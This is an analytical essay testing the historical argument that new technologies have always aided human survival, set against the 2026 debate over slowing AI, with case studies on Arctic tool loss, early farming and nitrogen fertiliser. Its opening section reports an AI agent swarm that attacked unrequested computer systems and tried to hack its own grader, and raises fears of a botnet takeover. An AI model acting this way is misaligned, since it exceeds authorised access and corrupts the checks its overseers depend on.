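# The argument that human survival has always depended on new tools, and its limits as an argument about AI

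## The argument and how it is used about AI

The argument from technological history is that people should adopt a new technology without much delay because new tools have benefited people in the past. The argument is much older than artificial intelligence (AI), but investors, politicians and some scientists now apply it to AI. They say that humans have always depended on tools to survive, that past inventions did far more good than harm, and that most alarms about those inventions proved false, so calls to slow AI down deserve the same scepticism. The strength of the argument depends on what happened in the historical cases and on how closely AI resembles them.

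### The dispute of September 2026

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay calling for slower gains in AI capabilities. Amodei (2026) gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about that summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. The second was an incident at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, involving a swarm of AI agents, which are AI systems that pursue a goal over many steps and choose their own actions. The agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, and tried to hack the program that was grading their work. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, but Amodei worried that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm that misbehaved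 as badly could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

He proposed that each leading company give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of development, and that governments then seek agreements with authoritarian states. He did not propose to stop training models. *Top AI Leaders Call for AI Slowdown* (Day, 2026) collected the first replies. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed and promised to admit outside evaluators too, and Elon Musk of SpaceX wrote "Dario is right."

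Jensen Huang, who runs Nvidia, the maker of most of the chips that AI developers use, did not agree. He told a conference in Los Angeles on 14 September that the panic had created a false choice between fast innovation and safety, and he took a call on stage from President Trump, who dismissed the dangers as a hoax (The Straits Times, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang puts Trump on speakerphone while downplaying AI risks*). The next day he told another conference that the industry needed no new laws and advised running as fast as you can (Stanciuc, 2026, *“We don’t need any new laws,” Jensen Huang tells Dreamforce*). But in a CBS interview he said he wanted to go "as fast as we can, but not faster than we should", and that compromising safety "can't happen" (quoted in Hong, 2026, *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’*). Only weeks earlier, he had said that laboratories should pace themselves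 if they felt out of control (Dina, 2026, *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*). So Huang and Amodei both think that AI development can go too fast, but they disagree about whether it had done so and whether anyone outside the companies should have a say in its speed.

Huang makes little use of history. His main case is that safety is an engineering problem, that companies should put engineers on it, and that existing law can hold them to account. He did not defend speed by pointing to steam or electricity. The closest he came to a historical argument was a list of forecasts about AI that he said had all turned out wrong. In the Chinese account by 龙 (2026), *黄仁勋发声：“AI末日论”是“不讲科学的哗众取宠”*, the list includes predictions that AI would replace radiologists within five years, that it would write 90% of code within six to twelve months, and that half of entry-level jobs would vanish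 within nine months. It also includes the older worry that GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, was too dangerous to release.

That argument relies on a very short history of false alarms. Most of the items are forecasts about work, which have little bearing on whether AI systems might escape control. The forecast about code was more early than wrong, at least inside the leading laboratories, where AI now writes most of the code. Huang counted forecasts that come true late together with those that never come true, but the two should count differently.

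Each side accuses the other of self-interest, with some reason. Nvidia's shares fell 3.4% on the Monday after the essay. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, noted that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. He doubts that the industry should police itself at all. These interests are good reasons to check what both men say, but they don't show whether the historical argument is sound.

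Amodei concedes much of the argument. He writes that AI, used carefully, can be "the latest in a long line of technological miracles". His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he survived a cancer that doctors could not have treated fifty years ago. In November, Amodei (2026) went on to reject a pause as infeasible and undesirable in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, but he proposed legislation that includes speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. He accepts that past technology did great good and that delay leads to deaths, yet he still wants to slow down. Unless he is inconsistent, the argument against slowing down needs more premises than those two.

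### The premises

Written out in full, the argument has five premises and a conclusion:

1. *Dependence premise*: human groups have needed tools, and new ones, in order to survive.
2. *Track-record premise*: new technologies have, on balance, made people better off.
3. *False-alarm premise*: past warnings about new technologies were mostly wrong.
4. *Cost-of-delay premise*: slowing a beneficial technology costs lives and welfare.
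5. *Similarity premise*: AI is like past technologies in the respects that made those turn out well.
6. *Conclusion*: people should adopt AI without much delay.

Hardly anyone states all five. The similarity premise in particular tends to go unsaid, and it is the only one that mentions AI.

The dependence premise combines two claims. The first is that people need the tools they already have, which can be tested by looking at groups that lost theirs. The second is that people need *new* tools. This takes more evidence, because there must have been a threat that existing tools could not have met, such as a colder climate or a population too large for its food supply. Even if both claims are true, a particular invention may be dispensable. People who would freeze without fur clothing do not need every new garment. Anyone who argues from the dependence premise that people need AI has to name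 the threat and explain why other tools could not meet it.

The track-record premise is true only if the gains outweigh the harms across all new technologies, including the ones that people abandoned and forgot. Checking this requires a list of technologies chosen without regard to how they turned out, a measure of "better off", and a decision about whose welfare counts and over how many years. Forecasters call the set of past cases to which they compare a new case the *reference class*, and the frequency of an outcome within that set the *base rate*. If, hypothetically, 95 of 100 comparable inventions did more good than harm, the base rate would be 95%, and a person who knew nothing else about the next invention should expect the same odds. The base rate depends on which inventions count as comparable, so comparing AI with household appliances will give a different rate from comparing it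 with weapons.

Governments license drugs, inspect boilers and certify aircraft, and some of those rules delayed products for years. The good record of these technologies came from the inventions and the rules together, so it can't show by itself that the rules and delays were unnecessary.

The false-alarm premise needs the same care in choosing which warnings to count. Silly ones are easy to find, such as those people once raised about coffee, but a fair count would start from what people warned about at the time and include the warnings that proved right. It would also have to account for warnings that people heeded, because a harm that someone prevented looks, years later, much like a harm that was never coming. The severity of the harm matters as well as how often warnings are wrong, so a smoke alarm that is wrong nine times in ten is still worth having if it detects a real fire the tenth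 time.

The cost-of-delay premise is close to true by definition, since it speaks of slowing a *beneficial* technology. If a drug saves 10,000 lives a year, then approving it a year late costs about 10,000 lives. (Marc Andreessen, an American investor, went as far in a 2023 manifesto as to call deaths that a prevented AI would have prevented a form of murder.) But the premise gives only one side of the account. Suppose that AI would bring benefits worth *b* a year, that a delay of *t* years would lower the probability of a disaster by Δ*p*, and that the disaster would cost *L*. The delay costs roughly *b* × *t* and saves roughly Δ*p* × *L*, so it is worthwhile when

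Δ*p* × *L* > *b* × *t*.

If the disaster would destroy the equivalent of 1,000 years of benefits, a one-year delay is worthwhile as soon as it lowers the probability of disaster by more than one in a thousand. Past inventions can help to estimate *b* but give almost no help with Δ*p*, which depends on what developers would do with the time. Amodei thinks this was the right question to ask about the 2023 calls for a pause, but that it had no good answer then because the models were too weak for anyone to learn much from them about controlling strong ones. He now thinks that an extra year or two of work on current models could greatly reduce the risk. His opponents can reply that Δ*p* might be negative, because a delay could raise the probability of disaster if one country slows and a less careful rival does not.

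Defenders of the similarity premise need to say which features of past technologies made them turn out well, and then show that AI has those features. Plausible candidates are that people stayed in control of their machines, that most accidents were small enough to learn from, and that inventions spread slowly enough for law and custom to adjust. A difference between AI and past technologies that weakens the inference is called a *disanalogy*. Much of the disagreement about AI is over whether it is a *general-purpose technology*, meaning one used across most of the economy, like steam power, electricity or computing, or is on the way to *superintelligence*, an AI system that outperforms humans at nearly all mental work. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor take the first view. If superintelligence arrives, the reference class of past inventions may contain nothing comparable,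 since none of them outperformed humans so broadly.

### Survival by craft and by knowledge

The premise that humans depend on tools to survive is ancient. In Plato's dialogue *Protagoras*, the sophist Protagoras tells a story in which the Titan Epimetheus gives fur, claws, speed and wings to the animals and has nothing left for humans, who are naked, barefoot and unarmed. His brother Prometheus steals fire and skill in the crafts from the gods, and people use these to make houses, clothes and shoes and to get food from the earth.

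Those who cite the myth in favour of technology tend to leave out what happens next. Even after people had fire and craft, wild animals killed them while they lived scattered. When they gathered into cities for safety, they wronged one another and scattered again. Zeus feared that humanity would die out, so he sent people justice and a sense of shame to let them live together. Protagoras tells the story to explain why every citizen has a share in political judgement. In his account, humans depend on the ability to govern themselves as well as on tools, which came first and were not enough.

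The physicist David Deutsch makes the modern case in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), where he attacks the idea that the Earth is a natural life-support system for people. He writes that a winter night in primeval Oxfordshire might kill a person without clothing or other technology within hours. People survive there today because of what other people learned to make. His claim applies to the present as much as to the Stone Age, and it is hard to fault where cold nights are concerned.

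In a talk at the TEDGlobal conference in Oxford in July 2005, Deutsch argued more broadly that the universe keeps producing new dangers and that surviving each one takes specific knowledge. A supernova a few light years away would kill everyone on Earth today. Most species and civilisations that ever existed are gone. In his view, human survival depends on "whether we create the relevant knowledge in time", not on chance. He concluded that because no precautionary principle can protect anyone from a problem nobody has foreseen, a society needs the ability to fix problems more than a habit of avoiding them.

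This is the best version of the dependence premise, because it explains why people should go on needing new tools indefinitely. A society that froze its technology would be safe only from the dangers it had already learned to handle. As a case for building AI quickly, though, the argument has two gaps. First, Deutsch's point about precaution covers *unforeseen* problems. He says in the same talk that there won't be much argument when people know a disaster is coming and know how to avoid it for less than it would cost. People have foreseen loss of control over AI and discussed it at length, whatever one thinks of its probability. Second, the necessary knowledge has to arrive "in time". People might need to know how to control a powerful AI system by a certain date, and building the system faster brings that date forward. Amodei proposes slowing capabilities so that "risk prevention has time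 to keep up". A reader who accepts everything in Deutsch's talk could support that proposal, or could oppose it if AI is the quickest route to the knowledge that some other danger will demand.

### From past panics to AI

The best-known use of the argument about AI is Andreessen's essay "Why AI Will Save the World", which his venture capital firm a16z published in 2023 and which touches on nearly every premise. Andreessen writes that people have used their intelligence to raise their standard of living about 10,000-fold in 4,000 years. (Economic historians estimate that income per head has risen by a factor of some tens even in rich countries, although such estimates are poor at valuing goods that did not exist before.) He expects AI to add to that intelligence and so raise living standards further. He considers AI as important as electricity and microchips, and probably more so.

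Early on, he says that every new technology that mattered, from electric lighting to cars to radio to the internet, set off a moral panic, by which he means a contagious belief that the technology will destroy the world, society, or both. He credits the Pessimists Archive, a project that collects old alarms about technology. He concedes that "many new technologies have led to bad outcomes", and that these were often the same technologies that did the most good. He therefore grants that a panic does not prove there is nothing to worry about. But he argues that a moral panic is irrational by nature, since it inflates what may be a real concern until nobody can think clearly about it. He says the world is now in a full-blown panic about AI.

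This concession weakens his argument more than he acknowledges. If some technologies did real harm, the record of panics justifies at most some general skepticism about warnings. How much skepticism depends on how often such warnings have proved true, which he does not estimate. Calling the worry about AI a moral panic also assumes that people have exaggerated it, which is the point in dispute. He seems to see the difficulty. After several paragraphs on the motives of those who raise the alarm, he says that impugning their motives is not enough and that he should consider the arguments on their merits.

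When Andreessen reaches the fear that AI might kill everyone, he makes little use of history. He mentions Prometheus as a myth about the fear of technology, and remarks that fire burned down cities and was also the foundation of civilisation. But his answer rests mainly on a claim about what AI is. He says it is a computer program, "owned by people and controlled by people, like any other technology". In his view it is not alive, has no goals, and will no more come to life than a toaster will. He considers it a category error to expect AI to want anything. Here he is arguing directly for the similarity premise. His case depends on that premise, and the list of past panics adds little to it and can't replace it.

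The claim has held up only in part. Companies now sell agents, and users give them goals. An agent does not have to be alive to pursue a goal by means its owners never wanted. This happened in the OpenAI incident, as Amodei describes it, and for a while the people who owned the system did not control it. Huang has a response to this problem, which Andreessen did not need to address in 2023. According to the Korean report by 황 (2026), *젠슨 황, 트럼프와 공개 통화⋯"AI 늦추는 전략은 잘못"*, Huang says that a real loss of control inside a company is serious, but that engineers can find the cause, improve the process and tighten the monitoring, as they do with other products. This defends the similarity premise better than the toaster comparison does, because people could in fact repair past technologies after a failure. The defence holds only as long as failures stay small enough to repair. Amodei fears they won't,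 and a single incident with little damage is consistent with both views.

### Three conclusions in one

Andreessen writes that spreading AI is a moral obligation, "far from a risk that we should fear". He combines three conclusions, as people often do: that AI will be good on balance, that nobody should slow it down, and that it poses no *existential risk*, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. These conclusions need different evidence, and some people hold one without the others.

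The track record of past technologies is at least the right kind of evidence about whether AI will be good on balance. Whether to slow AI is a different question, which depends on how faster and slower development compare. Someone might put the chance of catastrophe from AI at 2%, judge the technology well worth having, and still want a year's delay if it would lower the chance to 1%. Amodei's position is of this kind. Someone else could just as consistently think AI very dangerous and oppose a slowdown because a rival would get there first. Trump's stated reason for speed is also competition. In a social media post quoted by Hong, he wrote, "Whoever wins AI, WINS." He adds that AI will be bigger than the Industrial Revolution, but he uses the comparison to show how much there is to win. Karpf wants regulation because he thinks commercial incentives steer every new technology toward making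 money, which would be a reason for rules even if AI could not cause extinction.

The denial of existential risk is the strongest conclusion drawn from the history of technology, and the one that history supports least. The average effect of past inventions reveals little about the worst case, because a hundred inventions can do good on average while one of them carries a small chance of ending everything. Huang's "0% chance" referred only to the world ending by 2030, so a person could agree with him and still worry about 2040. The historical record is also subject to an *observation selection effect*, a bias that arises because some outcomes would leave nobody to observe them. Everyone who looks back over the history of technology belongs to a species that survived it, whether the odds of survival were good or poor.

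## Arctic peoples and explorers: when losing tools was fatal

The most direct way to test whether survival depends on tools is to look at people who lost theirs or arrived somewhere without the right ones. The best evidence comes from the Arctic. *The cultural niche* (Boyd, Richerson and Henrich, 2011) gathers this evidence to argue that humans can live in so many habitats because they learn from one another, and that individual intelligence would not have been enough. The people who left Africa were tropical foragers, but their descendants reached the Arctic Ocean by 30,000 years ago, and genetic change contributed little to this.

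### Life on the sea ice

The Central Inuit, who include the Netsilik of King William Island in the Canadian Arctic, lived through winter months that averaged −25 °C to −35 °C, much colder than Deutsch's winter night in Oxfordshire. They made parkas from caribou skins, whose air-filled hairs insulate better than seal or bear fur, and took the skins in autumn, when the fur was the right thickness. They wore five layers on their feet. To keep boots watertight, women sewed them with a double stitch, using bone needles that made holes narrower than the sinew thread.

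Clothes alone were not enough to survive a storm, so the Central Inuit cut blocks of snow with a bone knife and built vaulted houses about 3 metres high. Skins hung inside kept the snow walls near freezing while the room warmed to between 10 °C and 20 °C. With no trees to burn, they carved lamps out of soapstone, filled them with seal fat and used moss as a wick. They cooked over these lamps and melted sea ice for water. To catch a seal, a hunter found one of its breathing holes, sniffed it to check that it was still in use, and felt out the shape of the chamber below with a curved piece of antler. Then he laid a bit of down over the opening and stood motionless in the dark, sometimes for hours, until the down moved. When he harpooned the seal, the head of the harpoon came off inside it and held it on a line.

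Boyd and colleagues doubt that anyone marooned there could work all this out alone. The tools depend on one another, since the lamp burns seal fat, getting the fat takes a harpoon, and nobody can stand for hours at a breathing hole without the clothes. Trial and error also works much better from a good starting point. A small random change to a decent bow is about as likely to help as to hurt, but a large one almost always makes the bow worse. A lone inventor might improve a bow a little over a lifetime, but the improvements would die with him unless other people copied the bow and started where he stopped. Skills and knowledge that build up this way over generations, beyond what any individual could have invented, are called *cumulative culture*.

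### Franklin, Amundsen and the Polar Inuit

Sir John Franklin's last expedition was a rough test of whether clever people could survive in the Arctic without this knowledge. Franklin, an experienced Arctic traveller, sailed from Britain in 1845 with two ships, a large library and food for three years. According to Boyd and colleagues, no British polar expedition had ever been better equipped. Ice trapped the ships at King William Island, and when food ran short the men set out on foot. All of them died of starvation and scurvy, perhaps made worse by lead from their tinned food. The Netsilik had by then lived on the island for almost a thousand years, and their name for its main harbour means "lots of fat". The Norwegian explorer Roald Amundsen reached the same island in 1903 and spent two winters there. He went looking for the Netsilik, who taught him to sew clothes from skins, catch seals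 and drive dogs. His expedition survived and went on to complete the first voyage through the Northwest Passage.

The comparison is imperfect because Franklin had more than a hundred men to feed and Amundsen had six. An island that supported small bands of hunters might not have fed Franklin's crew even if every man had known how to hunt seals. The comparison is also odd evidence for the claim that people need the *latest* tools, since Franklin's men carried the products of the most industrialised country in the world and died where people with antler harpoons were doing well.

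The Polar Inuit of northwest Greenland are a better-controlled case, because the same people can be compared in the same place before and after they lost tools. In the 1820s an epidemic killed many of the older people who knew how to make tools, and custom required the survivors to bury the dead with their possessions. Explorers who wintered there in 1853 and 1861 found a group without kayaks, bows or leisters (three-pronged fishing spears). Their snow houses lacked the long entrance passages that kept other Inuit warm. They could not hunt caribou, could take seals for only part of the year, and caught few of the char that filled local streams. They remembered kayaks and bows but could not work out how to make them. Their population shrank until around 1862, when migrants from Baffin Island arrived with the missing tools. The Polar Inuit adopted them at once, and the population grew again.

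This is good evidence that people can lose tools they need and be unable to reinvent them within forty years. But the Polar Inuit survived those forty years, so kayaks and bows determined whether their population grew or declined, not whether it survived. Some of the decline may also have come from the after-effects of the epidemic, and some of the recovery from the migrants themselves. This account takes all three cases from Boyd and colleagues, who have a theory to support.

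### How a small group can lose a skill

The Polar Inuit lost their tools suddenly, when the experts died. Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, described how a group can also lose tools more slowly, just because its population shrinks.

Suppose *N* people learn a skill, such as making nets, and each tries to copy the most skilled person of the previous generation. A typical copy falls short of the original by α, which is larger for skills that are harder to learn. People also guess, experiment and make mistakes, so their copies vary, and β measures how widely. Occasionally a copy is better than the original. With more learners, the best copy is likely to be better, and everyone in the next generation tries to copy it.

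Henrich assumed that skill follows a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long upper tail. The best of *N* people then exceeds the average by about β ln *N*, and the average learner in the next generation falls short of that best person by α − 0.577β. Subtracting the shortfall from the lead gives the change in average skill per generation:

Δ*z̄* = −α + β(0.577 + ln *N*).

Skill holds steady when the number of learners, *N*, equals e^(α/β − 0.577). Below that threshold, the group gradually gets worse at the craft, even though everyone copies the best person available. In *Model 9*, a tutorial on the model, Mesoudi uses α = 30 and β = 15. This gives a threshold of 4.15 learners, so a group of four loses the skill and a group of five improves it.

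Harder skills need far more people. If β is 1, a skill with α = 7 needs about 616 learners and one with α = 9 needs about 4,550. The changes per generation, in arbitrary units, are:

| Learners | Easier skill (α = 7) | Harder skill (α = 9) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5,000 | +2.1 | +0.1 |
| 1,000 | +0.5 | −1.5 |
| 500 | −0.2 | −2.2 |

A population that falls from 5,000 learners to 1,000 would go on improving at the easier craft while it lost the harder one.

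### The dispute over Tasmania

Henrich built the model to explain why people in Tasmania lost tools after rising seas cut it off from Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. About 4,000 people lived there when Europeans arrived, and he estimates from this that any one craft had 800 to 1,000 learners. Their toolkit had about 24 items. Aboriginal Australians across the strait had nearly all of these and hundreds more, including spear-throwers, boomerangs and nets. At Rocky Cape in Tasmania, archaeologists found three stone tools for every bone tool from 7,000 years ago and fifteen for every bone tool from 4,000 years ago. The bone tools disappear about 3,500 years ago. Stone tools, which are easier to learn to make, improved a little over the same period.

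The mathematics has held up fairly well. Vaesen (2012), in *Cumulative Cultural Evolution and Demography*, replaced the Gumbel distribution with an ordinary bell curve and found that small populations still lose skills, although it takes a bigger fall in numbers. He also warned against using the model to explain gains from population growth. Henrich assumes that everybody finds and copies the best practitioner. This is cautious for explaining a loss, because worse copying would lose skills faster, but it overstates how quickly a growing population would improve. The model therefore gives little support to the claim that more people will always mean more invention.

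The archaeological evidence is weaker. In *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016) note that bone points are the only kind of artefact that Tasmanians are known to have stopped making. Making one meant breaking a long bone and rubbing the broken end on something rough. Tasmanians kept weaving baskets and building seaworthy bark canoes and waterproof shelters, all of which are harder. Henrich himself had written that the Tasmanians had "likely lost, or never developed" the items on his longer list, so it may include tools they never had. Later in 2016, Henrich, Boyd and colleagues defended the model in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution* but left Tasmania for a separate paper, saying that little depends on one example. That may be true of their theory, but the evidence both sides had presented by then establishes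 only the loss of bone points, not a general loss of complexity.

Tests elsewhere give mixed results. Vaesen and colleagues counted eight studies that compared population size with at least one rival explanation for the complexity of toolkits, and only two of them favoured population size. Henrich and colleagues answer that most of the negative studies measured the size of a single group, when they should have counted everyone who shares information, including visitors and trading partners. This is a reasonable point, but *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (Collard, Ruttle and colleagues, 2013) used the same kind of measure for 40 farming and herding societies and found that larger ones had more tools, with more parts. An earlier study of 20 hunter-gatherer groups had found no such link. Experimental results are also mixed. In *Increasing population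 size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* (Fay, De Kleine and colleagues, 2019), 543 students made paper planes in chains. Where each student saw one predecessor's plane, the planes flew 1.2 metres farther over eight rounds, but where students saw two or four, the planes did not improve. In the experiments that favour larger groups, people could pick out the best performer and ignore the rest, which Fay's students could not do.

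Among hunter-gatherers, the risk of running out of food seems to predict tool complexity better than population size does, according to the surveys reviewed in *Expanding the causal menu* (2024). This supports the dependence premise, since people who needed their tools more would be expected to have more elaborate ones, but it weakens Henrich's explanation. Tasmania is awkward for the premise whichever explanation is right. Its people needed tools, but they lived for some ten thousand years, through changes of climate, with one of the simplest toolkits on record. It is hard to argue that they needed a steady supply of new tools.

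### Proven and untried tools

Generations of hunters had refined the tools in the Arctic cases, and the people who borrowed them could see others thriving with them. Amundsen could see that the Netsilik were warm in caribou skin, so he did not have to work out why it was better than wool. The Polar Inuit took up the kayak again from people who arrived with working kayaks and knew how to build them.

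A practice with a long record can be safe to follow even if people don't understand why it works. Boyd and colleagues describe Fijian food taboos that keep pregnant women from eating fish likely to poison them. The women share the taboos but give quite different reasons for them, and the taboos protect them regardless. Miu, Rendell and colleagues (2024), in *The refinement paradox and cumulative cultural evolution*, likewise argue that complex products of collective improvement favour blind copying. An untried tool has no such record, so nobody can safely copy it without understanding it. Old practices can be harmful too. Boyd and colleagues note that people who copy what is common or prestigious will also pick up harmful habits, as long as the harm isn't obvious.

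The Arctic evidence strongly supports keeping proven tools and borrowing them from people who do well with them, but it gives much less support to adopting a tool that nobody has experience living with.

One reply is that every proven tool was once untried. Somebody built the first snow house, and a rule against untried tools would have kept humanity in the tropics. The reply is right that a society needs people who try things. In Henrich's equation, if nobody ever experimented or made a lucky mistake, β would be zero and the average skill would fall by α every generation, however large the population.

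This leaves open how people should try new tools. Boyd and colleagues describe one new tool whose history is fairly well known. When guns reached West Greenland, hunters could not use them from kayaks, because the boat veered off course while they took aim. In 1824 a respected hunter named Jens Reimer tried trailing a line behind his kayak, which failed. He then fixed a wooden plate to the stern, like a ship's rudder, but it was noisy and the fastenings broke. Younger hunters copied him anyway and hid their crude rudders below the waterline out of embarrassment. The hidden plates turned out to steady the boat well enough for shooting. Hunters spent the next fifty years improving them into the modern kayak keel.

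Reimer risked little by experimenting. If the plate failed, he lost some seals and could go back to the harpoon or shoot from the shore. Other hunters could watch before they joined in, and a bad design hurt mainly the person who had built it. Henrich's model also assumes that failures do limited harm, since failed experiments drop out because nobody copies them. Huang's view that engineers can repair AI as they do other products rests on the same assumption, which is largely fair for the chatbots and coding tools that people have used for several years. For much more capable AI agents, there is no equivalent of the Netsilik to learn from, so someone has to go first. The keel is a good precedent for that only if a failed trial would do about as little harm as one of Reimer's.

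## Farming and nitrogen fertiliser: tools that populations came to need

People who took up farming, and much later nitrogen fertiliser, lost the option of going back over the following generations, because the extra food allowed populations to grow beyond what they could feed without it. A Greenland hunter whose new rudder failed, by contrast, could go back to his harpoon. Billions of people now need both farming and fertiliser, but this does not show whether anyone needed them at the start. The case that people did is much stronger for fertiliser than for farming.

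### The health of the first farmers

Farming began about 12,000 years ago in the Fertile Crescent of the Middle East. It spread from there and also started independently in other parts of the world. Since the 1980s archaeologists have reported that early farmers were shorter than the hunter-gatherers before them, and that their bones more often show signs of disease. Later studies have mostly agreed, according to the review *Evolution of Lactase Persistence*, though at some sites height did not fall. The usual explanation is that early farmers ate a narrower range of foods, faced a higher risk of famine, and caught more infections because they lived in settled villages.

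Adult height is a rough record of childhood health, but it also depends on genes, and most early farmers in Europe were newcomers with different genes. *The population genomics of archaeological transition in west Iberia* estimated people's heights from their DNA alone and found that European foragers were genetically tall and that predicted height dropped sharply when farming arrived. Some of the lost height may therefore reflect a change in population rather than diet.

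Marciniak, Bergey and colleagues (2022), in *An integrative skeletal and paleogenomic analysis of stature variation*, tried to separate genetic from environmental effects on height by studying both the bones and the DNA of 167 Europeans who lived between 38,000 and 2,400 years ago. For each person they calculated a polygenic score, which adds up the small effects that many DNA variants have on the height of living Europeans. They compared the height predicted by the score with the height estimated from the long bones. Relative to the foragers before them, people of the Neolithic, the first farming period, were 3.8 cm shorter than their scores predicted. If farming had made no difference, chance would produce a gap that large about 4% of the time. Later peoples gradually regained the height.

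The result is less certain than that figure suggests. Only 23 of the 167 people were foragers, and the polygenic score accounts for only 8% of the variation in height. When the team also adjusted for each person's overall ancestry, the gap shrank to 2.8 cm, and a gap at least that large would arise by chance about 12% of the time. They consider this an overcorrection, since ancestry and the score partly measure the same thing, but they still advise caution. They also report that an earlier study by Cox and colleagues found similar average heights before and after farming arrived. That study used 1,159 skeletons and DNA from 1,071 people, but the bones and the DNA mostly came from different individuals.

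The signs of illness are even harder to interpret. Of the 18 Neolithic people whose skulls were complete enough to check, 14 had at least one of three marks of childhood stress, such as pitted bone or thin bands in the tooth enamel. But so did 12 of 13 people from the Bronze Age, when height had already recovered. Only five foragers had skulls complete enough for comparison. This sample can't show whether farming made people sicker, so the evidence for that claim comes from other sites.

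Macintosh, Pinhasi and Stock (2016), in *Early Life Conditions and Physiological Stress following the Transition to Farming*, measured 407 skeletons from Central and Southeast Europe and found that growth was stunted after farming began and took about 6,000 years to recover. The first farmers in much of Europe therefore probably grew up in somewhat worse health than the foragers before them. The loss was a few centimetres of height and did not happen everywhere.

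*Multiproxy bioarchaeological data reveals interplay between growth, diet and population dynamics* found that farming populations in the central Mediterranean grew even though people's bodies were smaller, and explained the growth by women having children at shorter intervals. As an invented example, suppose a forager woman has four children, of whom 52% live to become parents, while a farmer has six, of whom 40% do. The forager leaves 2.08 grown children and the farmer leaves 2.4. The farmers' population then grows by 20% a generation and the foragers' by 4%, even though a larger share of the farmers' children die.

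Whether farming supports the track-record premise depends on who is counted and when. Cities, writing and medicine all came later and relied on farming, so in the long view it can be called a great success. However, six thousand years is about 240 generations, and the people who lived through the early ones suffered for benefits they never saw. The spread of farming also does not prove that it made its adopters better off, because a way of life that leaves more descendants can spread even if each of them is worse fed.

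### What happened to the foragers

Farming reached most of Europe because farmers moved there. *A genomic Neolithic time transect of hunter-farmer admixture in central Poland* reports that people from Anatolia and the Near East "largely replaced" the foragers of central and southern Europe. *Genetic continuity, isolation, and gene flow*, which covers 56 people from Central and Eastern Europe, likewise concludes that population turnover brought farming to almost all of the continent.

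There were exceptions. In the lower Dnipro valley, in present-day Ukraine, the same population persisted for 4,000 years, until the end of the Neolithic. In north-central Poland, foragers and farmers had children together over three millennia, and some foragers with no farmer ancestry still lived there around 4300 BCE. *Paleogenomic Evidence for Multi-generational Mixing between Neolithic Farmers and Mesolithic Hunter-Gatherers* reports mixing along the lower Danube too, but its evidence there is only four genomes. So foragers left some descendants in these places, even where their way of life disappeared.

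DNA shows that one population gave way to another, but not how. Violence and disease may both have played a part, but neither is needed to explain the change. With the invented birth rates above, if two groups started out equal in size, one would outnumber the other by more than seventeen to one after twenty generations, or about 500 years.

Europe's foragers had lived without farming for tens of thousands of years, through an ice age, so the human species did not need farming to survive. Some archaeologists have argued that hunting could no longer feed growing populations in the places where farming began. If they are right, those groups may have needed it. Across most of Europe, the threat to foragers was other people who already farmed. This supports one form of the dependence premise, that a group may need a tool because its neighbours have it. Trump's reason for speed, that whoever wins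 AI wins, is similar. Each competitor has a reason to adopt the tool, but this gives humanity as a whole no reason to want the competition.

Adopting farming did not always ensure a population's survival, either. Denmark's first farmers were later replaced in turn, according to *100 ancient genomes show repeated population turnovers in Neolithic Denmark* (Allentoft, Sikora and colleagues, 2024).

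The claim that humans survived because of their tools is true of the species, but it doesn't imply that any particular people survived. As farming spread, the human population grew larger than ever, yet most of Europe's forager peoples did not survive. Some writers fear that AI would put humans in the foragers' position. Even without that comparison, anyone who argues from survival has to specify whose survival they mean.

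### Crookes and the wheat shortage

Nitrogen fertiliser supports the argument better, because somebody identified the threat in advance. In 1898 the English chemist Sir William Crookes, in *Address of the President before the British Association*, told a meeting in Bristol that "all civilized nations" were in deadly peril of running short of food. The world's bread-eaters had increased from 371 million in 1871 to 516.5 million. They needed 2,324 million bushels of wheat a year for food and seed, but the last harvest had supplied only 1,921 million. A surplus of 300 million bushels from the year before had covered most of the gap and was now gone. Crookes thought the United States had no prairie left to plough and would be importing wheat within a generation. He doubted that Russia or Canada could replace it as an exporter.

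"It is the chemist who must come to the rescue", he said. He later turned the address into a book, *The Wheat Problem*. According to a contemporary review, he forecast a serious wheat shortage by 1931 if trends continued, and proposed that chemists find a way to take nitrogen from the air so that farmers could grow more wheat on the same soil.

The Spectator immediately compared Crookes's speech with the economist William Stanley Jevons's "sensational" warning of 1865 that coal would run out. The sceptics were right about the date, since in 1931 the world had so much wheat that the price collapsed. Farmers had ploughed up far more of the Canadian prairie than Crookes thought likely, and the United States was still exporting wheat. Synthetic fertiliser had little to do with the surplus, because farmers did not use much of it until decades later.

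The limit Crookes described was real, although he was wrong about when the shortage would come and about many other details. It came to matter later in the twentieth century, as the population grew much larger. Vaclav Smil (1999), an environmental scientist who wrote a history of the invention, judged that the world's population could not have grown from 1.6 billion in 1900 to six billion without synthetic ammonia. A simple count of true and false warnings could list Crookes's as false and miss that he was right about what would be needed to prevent the shortage. His warning was also a call to build something, so it does not fit a division between people who raise alarms and people who invent.

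Crookes's forecast covered only bread-eaters, mainly Europeans and their descendants overseas, whom he called "the great Caucasian race". He left out people who lived on rice or maize. He admitted that the deficit he predicted assumed Europeans would not eat maize or rye bread, so part of what he called starvation was a shortage of the food they preferred.

### Making ammonia from air

Plants need nitrogen to make protein, and a lack of it often limits their growth. Air is 78% nitrogen, but the atoms come in pairs, N₂, held together by a triple bond that plants can't break. Turning N₂ into a form plants can use is called *fixing* it. Before the twentieth century, most of the new nitrogen on farms came from bacteria on the roots of legumes such as peas and clover. Manure only returned nitrogen the animals had eaten. Farmers and factories could also buy guano from Peru and saltpetre from Chile,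 but those deposits were limited.

In October 1908 the German chemist Fritz Haber filed a patent for making ammonia directly from nitrogen and hydrogen:

N₂ + 3H₂ → 2NH₃.

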